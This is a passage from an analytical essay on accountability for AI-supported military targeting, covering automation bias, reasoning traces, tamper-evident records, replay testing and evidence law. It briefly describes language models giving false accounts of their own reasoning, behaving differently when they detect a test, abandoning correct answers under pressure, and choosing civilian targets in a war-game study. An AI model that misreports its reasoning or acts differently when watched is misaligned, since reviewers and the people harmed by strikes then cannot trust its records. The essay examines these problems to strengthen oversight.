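The argument also applies better to files than to recommendations. A system that finds a relevant intercept in two seconds makes it available to an officer who would never have found it by hand. But a recommendation to bomb a building gives the officer new information about the building only to the extent that the system has been right about similar buildings before.

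Better search tools also make it harder for commanders to excuse missing information. Suppose the model had access to the relief organization's list of shelters, but the page did not mention it. The list would still count as available information, because a direct search would have found it. Whether the officer was personally at fault would depend partly on whether anyone had warned officers that the page might omit such information.

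Ezekannagha recommends that units check the databases behind these systems on a fixed schedule, name a person responsible for them at each level, and control who may change the no-strike lists. She warns that a unit that neglects this work risks breaking the law systematically, even if all its commanders act in good faith. She also argues that operators must be able to edit or override the system's fire commands, because otherwise the system effectively makes the legal determination, even if a person formally approves it.

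### The comparison with human analysts

Commanders already rely on intelligence analysts, whose thoughts nobody can inspect. If that reliance is reasonable, relying on software is not unreasonable merely because its processing is hidden. The comparison then depends on why a commander can trust an analyst.

Voss, an intelligence officer in the US Air Force Reserve, writes that a reasonable decision requires a fair evaluation of the sources and methods behind an assessment, its uncertainties, and other possible explanations of the same evidence. American intelligence standards require analysts to provide all three and to separate evidence from assumption. The commander can then press for anything missing.

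A language model can show fairly well where its claims come from. If the page links each claim to a report, the officer can open the report and see who wrote it and when. But four reasons may share one origin. An analyst might have noticed the parked vehicles only because the informant had named the street, and might have identified them from his description. The page would then present two facts as independent when both depended on the informant's account.

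An AI system's method is harder to assess than an imagery analyst's. Analysts receive similar training, so an experienced commander knows roughly what they do and where they tend to go wrong. A model's description of its own method may be false. Claude 3.5 Haiku, for example, said it had added two numbers by carrying the 1, but it had used a different method.

Expressions of confidence cause misunderstandings even between people. On the American scale, "likely" can mean a probability of only 55 per cent, but a commander may take it to mean near-certainty. Before the 2021 drone strike in Kabul, the officer with authority to approve it heard that the strike team was "beyond reasonably certain" about the car. A model can write "highly likely" simply because intelligence reports often contain the phrase. Someone has to check past cases to establish what probability the phrase represents. If a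 well-calibrated system gives each of 100 buildings a 90 per cent probability of being a headquarters, about 90 of them will be headquarters.

The commander can also question an analyst, who may remember that she never opened a certain file. Asking a model "Are you sure?" is a poor check, because most of the models Wu tested abandoned correct answers when pressed. It is more useful to ask the system for everything in the files that suggests civilians are in the building, because the commander can open each item it finds. If it finds nothing, such evidence may still exist.

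Agreement between two analysts offers some reassurance because they may make different mistakes. Two runs of the same model share the same training and files, so their agreement offers less reassurance.

Human analysts often fall short of the standards too. Voss writes that they tend to accept or reject doubtful evidence completely instead of giving it partial weight, and to overlook missing information. Congress ordered yearly training in the analytic standards, and Voss presumes it did so because analysts were not applying them well. An AI system does not have to be perfect to deserve as much trust as an ordinary analyst, but an armed force needs some substitute for the training, the agreed vocabulary and the questioning.

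### Can a good track record replace an explanation?

Wood (2024), in *Explainable AI in the military domain*, argues that explanations mainly help the engineers who design and repair a system, while the people who use it in combat need to predict when it will work and when it will fail. He compares an AI system to a combat dog. The handler cannot read the dog's mind but, after long training together, can tell when it is about to misbehave. An animal psychologist might explain dogs better in general and still predict this one less well.

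Wood also thinks explanations can do harm. He cites an image classifier that produced almost identical heat maps to explain why a picture showed a husky and why the same picture showed a flute. Officers might take an explanation as proof that anyone can operate the system safely. In 1988 the American cruiser *Vincennes* shot down an Iranian airliner with 290 people aboard after its crew mistook it for a fighter. Wood blames failures in how the crew and their equipment worked together, which a clearer account of the system's calculations would not have fixed.

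The comparison with dogs is weaker when the system recommends buildings to bomb. A handler sees at once whether the dog behaved well, but an officer who approves a strike may never learn whether the building was a headquarters, so years of experience might teach the officer little about the system's errors. A software update can also change the system's behavior overnight.

Wood's criticism applies mainly to explanations of how a system works, and much less to reasons that cite a particular intercept, which the officer can then read.

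Testing could replace some of the missing experience, but an average error rate may not apply to the case at hand. Suppose a system made 1,000 past recommendations and 950 were right. It was right in 882 of the 900 that concerned vehicles and camps in open country, but in only 68 of the 100 that concerned buildings in cities. Its overall accuracy is 95 per cent, but an officer deciding about a city building should expect it to be wrong about a third of the time.

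Even an accuracy rate measured only on city buildings can mislead if headquarters are rare. Suppose a system correctly classifies 95 per cent of headquarters and 95 per cent of other buildings, and an air force runs it on a district with 2,000 buildings, 20 of them headquarters. It would identify 19 of the headquarters but also wrongly label 99 other buildings as headquarters, so most of its recommendations would be mistakes.

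Small tests add uncertainty. A system that is wrong 5 per cent of the time has almost a 1 in 20 chance of getting 60 cases in a row right. The enemy may also learn what the system looks for and park vehicles outside an empty school to mislead it.

A track record can therefore justify reliance without an explanation if the new case closely resembles many earlier ones whose outcomes are known. Locating a gun that has just fired may be such a case. In a later article on weapons that operate without supervision, Wood (2026) argues that people can keep control of a system by limiting its use in advance. An armed force could limit advice in the same way, letting officers rely on a system's recommendations for enemy artillery but not for city buildings. A track record cannot justify relying on a system for the proportionality judgment itself, because there is no agreed set of right answers to score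 it against.

### A test of models choosing targets

Drinkall tested how language models choose targets in 90 simulated crises, 30 each with GPT-4o, Gemini 2.5 and Llama 3.1. In every simulation, one model played six fictional countries for 14 turns. Each turn, each country chose up to three actions from a list of 30. Fifteen of the listed actions were military strikes, five each on military targets, dual-use targets such as bridges and power stations, and civilian targets such as hospitals and refugee camps.

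| Model | Simulations with at least one strike on a civilian target | Average number of such strikes per simulation |
|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 | 16.7% | 0.90 |
| GPT-4o | about a third | 1.50 |
| Llama 3.1 | 66.7% | 3.47 |

Drinkall also gave each civilian or dual-use target an expected death toll based on historical attacks, such as 5 for a bridge and 210 for a hospital. The average expected toll of the strikes the models chose rose from 16.5 in the first four turns to 27.7 in the last five.

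These figures come from older models, and the best current ones are far more capable. The study had no human players for comparison, and Drinkall acknowledges that filling half the list with strikes may have encouraged aggression. The models were also playing governments in a war game, not assessing intelligence about a building. The rates are therefore a poor guide to how often a current targeting system would recommend attacking a hospital.

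Under identical instructions, Llama 3.1 hit civilian targets in four times as many simulations as Gemini 2.5, so a good record for one model is little evidence that another will perform well. The rise over time is a reason to include long sessions in testing. The models also wrote private reasons for their actions, which Drinkall collected for later research but did not analyse, so the results do not show whether someone reading those reasons would have predicted the strikes on civilians.

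### Do written reasons help people catch mistakes?

Automation bias is the tendency to rely too much on automated output and to discount information that contradicts it. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* finds evidence of it in several fields, including medical diagnosis, and notes that its strength seems to vary with the task, the interface and whether people are accountable for the result. It leads people to act on wrong advice and to overlook problems that the system did not flag. The officer in the invented case would make the second error by not asking about a basement that was not mentioned on the page.

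Mishra, Holstein and colleagues (2026), in *When Modalities (Dis)Agree*, had 240 people judge used-car prices with advice from an AI system that was right 75 per cent of the time. Written explanations raised acceptance of correct advice from 69.9 to 74.6 per cent. People overrode 40.0 per cent of wrong advice without explanations and 37.7 per cent with them, a difference that may be due to chance.

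If both differences were real, explanations would lead people to accept about 3.5 more correct recommendations and 0.6 more wrong ones out of every 100. That would be worthwhile for someone buying a car, but not for an air force if bombing the wrong building is more than about six times as harmful as failing to bomb the right one.

Some participants also saw two separate assessments, one based on the car's photograph and one on its specifications. When the two agreed, people followed the advice more often, although the researchers had designed the task so that agreement did not indicate accuracy. Seeing the two disagree did not change people's decisions. An officer could similarly be more likely to follow an AI system's advice when it gives four reasons that all point to the same building, even if all four came from one informant.

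Experience with AI may affect how often people accept its wrong suggestions. In *Can AI Explanations Make You Change Your Mind?* (2025), participants made a choice before seeing the system's suggestion. With text explanations, participants new to AI switched to a wrong suggestion in 73.3 per cent of cases, compared with 36.9 per cent for those who had used AI before. But with bar charts, the experienced group switched to a wrong suggestion in 59.0 per cent of cases. Participants were not randomly assigned to these groups, so the groups may also have differed in other ways.

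*Communicating Uncertainty in AI-Supported Nurse Scheduling* (2026) found that explanations had no significant effect on how much advice users accepted or how confident they were, although users liked having them. Eye-tracking showed that users spent more time looking at the explanation and less at the shift plan. An officer who carefully reads an AI system's reasons might similarly spend less time on drone footage.

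*Beyond Explainable AI (XAI)* (2026) cites an earlier study that offers a reason for such results. People treated the presence of an explanation as a general sign of competence instead of examining its content. When the system was wrong, they did best in the conditions they liked and trusted least.

*Show me the evidence* (2026) divides remedies for over-reliance into methods that make people consider the evidence for themselves and methods that help them understand how reliable the system is. *Trusting the Tool* (2026) summarises earlier findings that explanations do reduce over-reliance when checking the answer is easier than working it out alone. Making people decide before they see the advice also helps, although given the 73.3 per cent figure, it is far from complete protection.

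Unlike car buyers and nurses, officers who approve strikes have relevant training and may face an investigation. They also work under more time pressure, which could cancel out those advantages. An armed force could measure the effect of written reasons directly by adding some deliberately wrong recommendations to an exercise and comparing how many its officers reject with and without the reasons.

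### What could the officer reasonably do with the page?

With a day to decide, a reasonable officer in the invented case would form a view of the building from the raw intelligence before reading the page. The officer would then check when the enemy headquarters last transmitted and whether the informant was also the source of the information about the vehicles. The officer would ask an imagery analyst which entrances the drone could see and have someone search the shelter list for the address. The officer would also need to check the estimate of civilian harm separately, because the page contains almost nothing about it.

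With ten minutes, the officer could still check the date of the transmission and search the list. If even that is impossible, and nobody has tested the system on city buildings, the page adds little to the officer's other intelligence. If that intelligence leaves the building's status in doubt, the officer must treat the building as civilian.

An officer who approved the strike only because the page was convincing is in a weaker position than one who checked the facts, especially if the officer had been warned in training that such pages can omit what mattered. If the air force had told its officers that the page shows the system's actual reasons, the officer's trust might have been reasonable. The air force would then have to justify what it told them.

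## What would a record need for a reviewer to rely on it?

A reviewer could rely on a record of an AI-supported strike if the armed force made it at the time, can show that nobody has changed it since, and kept enough of the system to run the recommendation again. The reasoning trace is only one part of that record. A trace with no mention of an improper influence is weak evidence that there was none, unless tests have shown that the system's traces nearly always include such influences. Military rules on AI mostly call for systems that people can understand and audit, and give little guidance on what to keep from a single strike.

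### Which record answers which question?

In the invented case of the three-storey building, a reviewer would need several records besides the model's page.

| What the reviewer must establish | Record that could prove it | What it would leave open |
|---|---|---|
| What information the system had | Every file and message it received, with dates and original sources | Whether the information was true |
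| Which system made the recommendation | Model version, settings, standing instructions and search software | How well that system works on city buildings |
| What the model wrote before answering | The unedited trace | Whether the trace left out something that mattered |
| What the officer saw | A copy of each screen, with opening and closing times | Whether the officer read and believed it |
| What the staff checked | Searches and calls with their results, including searches that found nothing | Whether another feasible check would have found more |
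| Which alternatives they rejected | The full list of candidates, weapons and times considered | Why they preferred this one |

The inputs have to be the original files, because a model's summary of an intercept may omit its date. The standing instructions matter because they can shape what the model writes. If a contractor had told the model to list only reasons that support its recommendation, a reviewer could infer very little from the absence of doubts in the trace.

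Viewing times are better for disproving that an officer read a page than for proving it. Most people need well over a minute to read 400 words, so an officer who closed a page of that length after eight seconds did not read it. If the page stayed open for five minutes, the officer may have been reading it or talking on the radio.

Such logs could help settle a public dispute. In April 2024 *+972 Magazine*, citing interviews with six unnamed Israeli intelligence officers, reported that soldiers approved recommendations from a system called Lavender after about twenty seconds. The Israeli army described Lavender as a database for cross-referencing intelligence and rejected the magazine's figures. The Cove, the Australian Army's professional discussion website, argues that either the procedure was too weak for that pace or the Israeli army had not documented it well enough to withstand independent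 review.

A list of all five candidate buildings with their scores is better evidence about rejected alternatives than a paragraph in the trace about having considered them, because a model can write such a paragraph after its answer is already fixed. The list would also help a reviewer decide whether another target offered a similar advantage with less danger to civilians.

### Showing that nobody changed the record

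Anyone with a language model can produce a convincing page of four reasons in a few seconds, so a reviewer needs proof that the page dates from the night of the strike. *Proof Is Becoming a Subscription* (Brinsa, 2026) describes a federal case in Texas in which an informant gave the government fabricated audiovisual material convincing enough to lead to an indictment, which prosecutors later had dismissed. Nobody has established that AI produced the material, and nothing in the public record suggests that a forensic examination exposed it. Brinsa expects courts to depend increasingly on a file's history, because the file itself may show no sign of forgery. A file's history matters even more for plain text, which has no lighting or sound to examine.

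A digital fingerprint, or cryptographic hash, can protect that history:

1. When the officer approves the strike, software computes a short string of characters from the whole record. Changing a single comma in the record would produce a different string.
2. The software immediately sends the string to a body outside the chain of command, such as an inspector general, which stores it with the time.
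3. If a reviewer later receives the record, the reviewer computes the string again and compares the two.

A match shows that the record existed in exactly this form when the outside body received the string, but not that the record was complete. The strings will match even if the software never saved the old target list. A reviewer also needs to know what the software was designed to save and whether anyone had switched part of it off.

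### Running the recommendation again

Replay means restoring the system as it was on the night, running it on the same inputs, and then changing one fact to see whether the recommendation changes. It tests the kind of counterfactual claim that a model makes when it explains what would have altered its answer. For the three-storey building, an investigator would proceed in four steps:

1. Restore the same model, settings, instructions and files.
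2. Run the system 100 times without changing anything, and count how often it recommends the building.
3. Remove one fact, such as the building's entry in the old target list, and run it another 100 times.
4. Put the entry back and repeat the third step with a different fact, such as the drone footage.

The unchanged runs check the restoration. If the system recommends the building in only three of them, either the restoration is faulty or the original recommendation was a rare result. An investigator who skipped this step might wrongly attribute a difference to the old list.

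Investigators can also add information. If they put the relief organization's list of shelters among the files and the system still recommends the building as a target, with the same four reasons, the air force could no longer blame the recommendation on a missing file. The staff would still have failed to search the list, but the air force would also have to explain the faulty system.

A replay shows how the system responds to a fact but not what the officer believed, so the result matters mainly if the officer relied on the system's ranking.

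### How a replay can mislead

Two runs on identical inputs can produce different results. Even if engineers remove the random choice between tokens, small rounding differences between computers may change one token, which can change all the text after it.

A few runs are therefore not enough to show that the old list affected the recommendation. Suppose an investigator runs the system five times with the list and five times without it, and it recommends the building four times with the list and twice without. If the system had a 60 per cent chance of recommending the building with or without the list, a gap of two or more would still appear in about a third of such comparisons.

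More runs can measure the list's effect precisely and still leave doubt about whether it mattered that night. If the system recommends the building in 60 per cent of runs with the list and 40 per cent without it, the list must have made the difference in at least a third of the recommendations made with it, but nobody can tell whether the officer's was one of them.

The model may also no longer exist. Suppliers withdraw old versions, and a dispute can end a government's contract with its supplier. The Cove reports that a US executive order ended Anthropic's federal contract in February 2026, and that the dispute then went to court. An armed force can store its own copy of an open-weight model. For a commercial model, it would need a contract requiring the supplier to keep each version used in operations. Running a successor model instead proves little, because different models can respond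 very differently to the same instructions.

The record also needs a copy of the databases as they were when the system searched them. If a clerk deletes the outdated entry the morning after the strike, a replay that searches the live database will not find it.

A model may also behave differently if it detects signs of a test. The date in its files might be two years old, its connection to the drone feed might be dead, or the edited inputs might contain an obvious gap. The model could then become more cautious and reject a building that it recommended in operation. Investigators can reduce this risk by restoring the original date, simulating the missing connections and making the edits look natural. They can also compare the unchanged runs with similar recommendations logged during ordinary operations. If the system mentions civilians far more often in the laboratory, the replay is a poor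 guide to what it did that night. But a trace with no mention of a test is weak evidence that the model detected no such signs, because traces also omit other influences.

### How much does a clean trace prove?

A clean trace can be weak evidence even if a trace that discloses an improper influence is strong evidence. Suppose, for example, that an air force's system makes 1,000 recommendations, and 100 of them rest on an improper factor, such as an outdated target list. The trace discloses the factor in 25 per cent of those 100 cases, and wrongly mentions it as a reason in 1 per cent of the other 900.

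| | Trace names the factor | Trace is clean | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rests on the improper factor | 25 | 75 | 100 |
| Does not rest on it | 9 | 891 | 900 |
| Total | 34 | 966 | 1,000 |

Before reading the trace, a reviewer should put the chance of an improper ground at 10 per cent. If the trace doesn't name the factor, the chance falls only to about 7.8 per cent (75 ÷ 966). If it does, the chance rises to about 74 per cent (25 ÷ 34).

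The difference arises because traces mention the factor 25 times as often when it was at work (25 per cent) as when it was not (1 per cent). Clean traces are common in both cases, at 75 and 99 per cent, so finding one barely helps a reviewer tell the two cases apart.

With a disclosure rate of 95 per cent, only 5 of the 100 improper recommendations would have clean traces. The chance that a recommendation with a clean trace rested on an improper ground would then be 5 ÷ 896, or about 0.6 per cent. A reviewer could reasonably give such a trace real weight.

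All these rates are assumptions, and measured disclosure rates vary widely. A force that wants to rely on clean traces would have to measure the disclosure rate on its own system, for the particular factor in dispute. Even if traces disclosed a planted factor in 95 of 100 test cases, the true rate could plausibly be from about 89 to 98 per cent.

The 74 per cent figure also depends heavily on the assumed rates. If traces wrongly mentioned the factor in 5 per cent of the proper cases instead of 1 per cent, there would be 45 false mentions and 25 true ones, so only 36 per cent of mentions would be correct. If the original rates applied but only 10 of the 1,000 recommendations were improper, about 20 per cent of mentions would be correct.

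An improper factor in a trace is therefore a good reason to preserve the system and run a replay, but it is not enough to convict anyone. Even at 74 per cent, about one in four such traces would be a false alarm, and a criminal conviction requires proof beyond reasonable doubt. The officer might also have had lawful grounds that did not depend on the system.

If reasoning traces disclose a problem only 25 per cent of the time, a trace that shows no problem should not be enough to clear anyone. The strength of an inference from silence, like the one the German prosecutor drew from the Kunduz radio traffic, depends on how likely the record was to show a problem if there was one.

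Using traces this way could also change them. If clean traces protected commanders, a contractor would have a reason to train its model to write clean ones. That training would lower the disclosure rate, and a reviewer who still relied on the old test result would trust the traces too much.

### What do current rules require?

Liivoja (2025), in *Principles of Responsible Military Artificial Intelligence and Applicable International Law*, compares seven sets of principles for military AI that governments have adopted. He finds that their provisions on explainability and traceability mainly call for the relevant people to understand the system and for others to be able to audit how it was built and tested.

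| Text | Status | Closest requirement to a record of reasons |
|---|---|---|
| NATO's Principles of Responsible Use | Adopted in October 2021 and restated in July 2024; not legally binding | Explainability and traceability, including through review of methods, sources and procedures |
| Political Declaration led by the United States | Issued in November 2023, with about 60 states endorsing it by November 2024; not legally binding | Transparent, auditable methods, data sources, design procedures and documentation |
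| US Directive 3000.09 | Defense Department policy, reissued in January 2023 | Weapon systems designed so that people can exercise appropriate judgment over the use of force |
| UK Joint Service Publication (JSP) 936 | Defence ministry directive, version 1.1, November 2024 | Identification of the people a system affects and an assessment of its effects on them |
| UN talks on autonomous weapons | Eleven guiding principles endorsed in 2019; states still divided over human control in September 2025 | Human responsibility, with no separate principle on explainability |
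| Proposed US Federal Rule of Evidence 707 | Not in force; redrafted in May 2026 | Proof that AI evidence is reliable, normally through an expert |

NATO's revised strategy of July 2024 lists the same six principles as the original, and the NATO Innovation Fund's *NIF Responsible Investment Strategy 2026* (2026) still refers to them. The Cove's 2026 article relies on the January 2023 version of the American directive and the November 2024 version of the British publication.

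These provisions mostly concern how a system is designed and tested. An armed force could have excellent documents on its training data and no copy of what an officer saw before a particular strike. Directive 3000.09 deals with autonomous and semi-autonomous weapon systems, so it may not cover software that only recommends a target to a person. The British provisions come closer, because the ethical principles that JSP 936 puts into practice require the relevant people to have an appropriate understanding of AI-enabled systems "and their outputs", which would include a recommendation. But this requirement does not oblige anyone to save the trace.

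The UN talks have focused on human control. In a joint statement in September 2025, 42 states called for "meaningful human control" over autonomous weapons. The Cove notes that Australia was not among them and that its position in the talks is close to those of the United States and Britain. The UN General Assembly, which has considered military AI more broadly, affirmed in December 2024 that the law of armed conflict applies at every stage of a military AI system's life. That affirmation does not specify which records a state must keep.

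Liivoja points out that the law of armed conflict does not require soldiers to have a set level of technical understanding. A soldier can lawfully fire a rifle without knowing the physics of bullets. But Liivoja argues that nobody can take constant care to spare civilians, as Protocol I requires, without understanding what a system can and cannot do. Records of past errors would help provide that understanding, so a force that discards them may find it harder to show that it took care.

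### Would a court admit the page as evidence?

Proposed Rule 707 would govern AI evidence in American federal courts, not military inquiries or international tribunals. It is relevant here because its drafters have tried to list what a judge should know before trusting a machine's conclusion. Rule 702 already requires human experts to show that their methods are reliable. The drafters worry that a party might avoid that requirement by presenting software output through a witness who only ran the program.

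The committee responsible published a first version for comment in August 2025. *Report of the Advisory Committee on Evidence Rules* (Furman, 2026), written by the committee's chair, describes the comments and the redraft. Many commentators found the term "machine-generated" too broad, and they disagreed about whether a party should always have to call an expert. Under the redraft, a party offering AI output as the equivalent of expert opinion must show that the output rests on sufficient data and a reliable method, reliably applied. The party would ordinarily need an expert to show this, but a judge could accept other proof in exceptional circumstances. The party must also give its opponent reasonable notice.

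The draft's explanatory note would have judges consider what records the system keeps and deletes, and whether anyone can reproduce or audit its output. They would also ask whether the developers had tested the system in conditions similar to those in the case, whether independent evaluators had examined it, and whether the opposing party had enough information about how it works. If nobody can explain how the system reached its result, a judge should usually find that the party offering the output has not proved the method reliable. But an expert could overcome this with evidence such as validation studies showing a low error rate.

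The committee decided in May 2026 not to seek comment on the redraft until it had consulted technology experts. It met again on 15 October. Bloomberg Law's *Proposed FRE 707 Stalls* (2026) estimated in May that no version could take effect for at least three years. Law360's *Judiciary Stuck In AI Rulemaking Rut As Attys, Judges Protest* reports that officials are moving towards shelving the judiciary's AI rules project. The US Justice Department thought the proposed rule unnecessary because Rule 702 already covered machine-generated evidence, according to Proskauer's *Machine Generated Evidence Challenges the Federal Rules*.

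Jeffrey Bellin, a law professor at Vanderbilt University, proposes using the hearsay rule instead (article summarized in Legal Theory Blog's *Bellin on Evidence Law’s AI Problem*, 2026). Under that rule, witnesses generally may not testify about what another person told them if the purpose is to prove that it was true. Bellin would extend the rule to statements by AI systems and keep the existing framework for deciding which of them to admit. The committee, however, thought the hearsay rule probably did not apply, because the rule's remedy is cross-examination and nobody can cross-examine software.

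Bellin's approach helps with the page in the invented case because hearsay law already separates two uses of a statement that a reviewer of an attack also needs to separate. If the air force offers the page to prove that the building was a headquarters, the model's statement has to be reliable. If it offers the page to show why the officer believed this, the main question is whether the officer read it, so the screen log would matter more than the model's accuracy. Furman's report gives a similar example, in which a statement is relevant to someone's state of mind only if that person heard it. A reviewer would still have to ask whether the officer's trust in the page was reasonable.

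### Proposals for records and tests

In *Military AI Challenges Human Accountability*, Khachatryan calls for tamper-resistant records of every input and decision, including the options considered or rejected and how people weighed military advantage against civilian harm. He also wants the names of the responsible people or teams recorded in each system's logs, from data collection to use in the field, so that an investigator could trace a fault to its source years later. That would help in the invented case, where someone had to decide whether to keep the old target list in the database.

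The Cove offers more modest procedures that a unit could start using at its next exercise. In one, an operator reads out the recommendation, the system's confidence score, the model's identifier and a warning about any doubtful data, and the commander acknowledges each item before approving the strike. In another, a legal officer asks five set questions. The first is whether the staff can identify the target as lawful from evidence independent of the AI. A separate review after the strike would record the model, the confidence score, the checks and any data warning.

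A recording of those exchanges would show what the commander heard and what the staff claimed to have checked, even if the model's supplier kept the trace secret. But a team that answers the same five questions every night may start giving the expected answers without thinking.

Several authors want explainability built in before a force buys or deploys a system. Assaad and Dorsey (2025), in *Designing Lawful Military AI*, propose making explainability and auditability design requirements, and argue that models whose reasoning nobody can question are poorly suited to military decisions. For language models, that requirement should be stricter, because a model's account of its own reasoning may be false. A contract could instead require the supplier to demonstrate a successful replay of a run six months later, using the same files and model version.

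Assaad and Dorsey also want legal reviews to continue after deployment, because software and its uses change. Project Maven, now the Maven Smart System, began by analysing video, and its operators later adapted it for targeting. A test of how well it recognized vehicles in video would not have shown whether it could help choose buildings to bomb. The Cove similarly suggests a new review whenever a supplier updates, retrains or replaces the model.

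Shoker and Dorsey argue in Opinio Juris that states should test the whole process, including the operators, the command structure and the time pressure, and should have to prove before deployment that the process can operate within the law. Their example of a test that measures the wrong thing is an Army exercise in which, according to the Pentagon, an AI assistant and a new layer of civilian data in its Maven system cut the time to validate information about civilians by 97 per cent. That figure measures speed, and the staff could have become much faster while missing as many shelters as before.

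A better exercise would include buildings whose true use the organizers know, some with outdated or misleading files, and would put officers under realistic deadlines. It could measure how often the system was wrong, how often the trace disclosed the misleading file and how often the officer noticed. The error rate would show how much weight a recommendation deserves, and the measured disclosure rate would replace the one assumed in the numerical example. Shoker and Dorsey would also require independent auditors, which is sensible because the force and its supplier both benefit from a good score.

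### Secrecy, speed and cost

Secrecy is the hardest objection to meet. The inputs to a targeting system may identify an informant, reveal which radios an air force can intercept, or help an enemy deceive the software. A supplier may also refuse to hand over its model. These are good reasons to withhold the record from the public, but they don't justify destroying it. A force could give a security-cleared reviewer access to the system on its own premises and publish only the fingerprint and the results of the replay.

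That arrangement leaves the survivors dependent on a reviewer they did not choose. The draft note to Rule 707 would set a higher standard for court cases by having judges consider whether the opposing party and independent evaluators could use the system. A court could let a security-cleared expert for the survivors propose changes to test, so that the government would not control both the evidence and the questions.

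The objection about speed is strongest for checks that people must make. The Cove describes a hypothetical commander who has ninety seconds to approve a recommendation, with thirty of those seconds for the legal adviser. Two people cannot search several databases and discuss five questions in that time. But software can save inputs, traces and screens without taking any of the commander's time, so a short deadline does not excuse missing logs.

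The force may also have set the deadline itself. Shoker and Dorsey report that American forces struck more than 13,000 targets in Iran in 38 days, which is over 340 a day. Some of those targets may have been about to move. But if the target was a building that would still be there the next day, a reviewer could ask why the staff had only ninety seconds and whether a longer check was feasible.

Text traces take little storage. A trace of 5,000 words takes up about 30 kilobytes, so 1,000 traces a day would fill roughly 11 gigabytes in a year, which would fit on an ordinary phone. Video and copies of large models need far more space, and someone has to keep old software running securely. Replays also take computing power, but investigators would need them only for disputed strikes and a random sample of others.

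Skilled staff may be the scarcer resource. The Pentagon's Civilian Protection Center of Excellence, which helps American forces reduce civilian harm, shrank from about 40 people to nine during 2025. Nine people could replay a few disputed strikes but could not review hundreds of recommendations a day.
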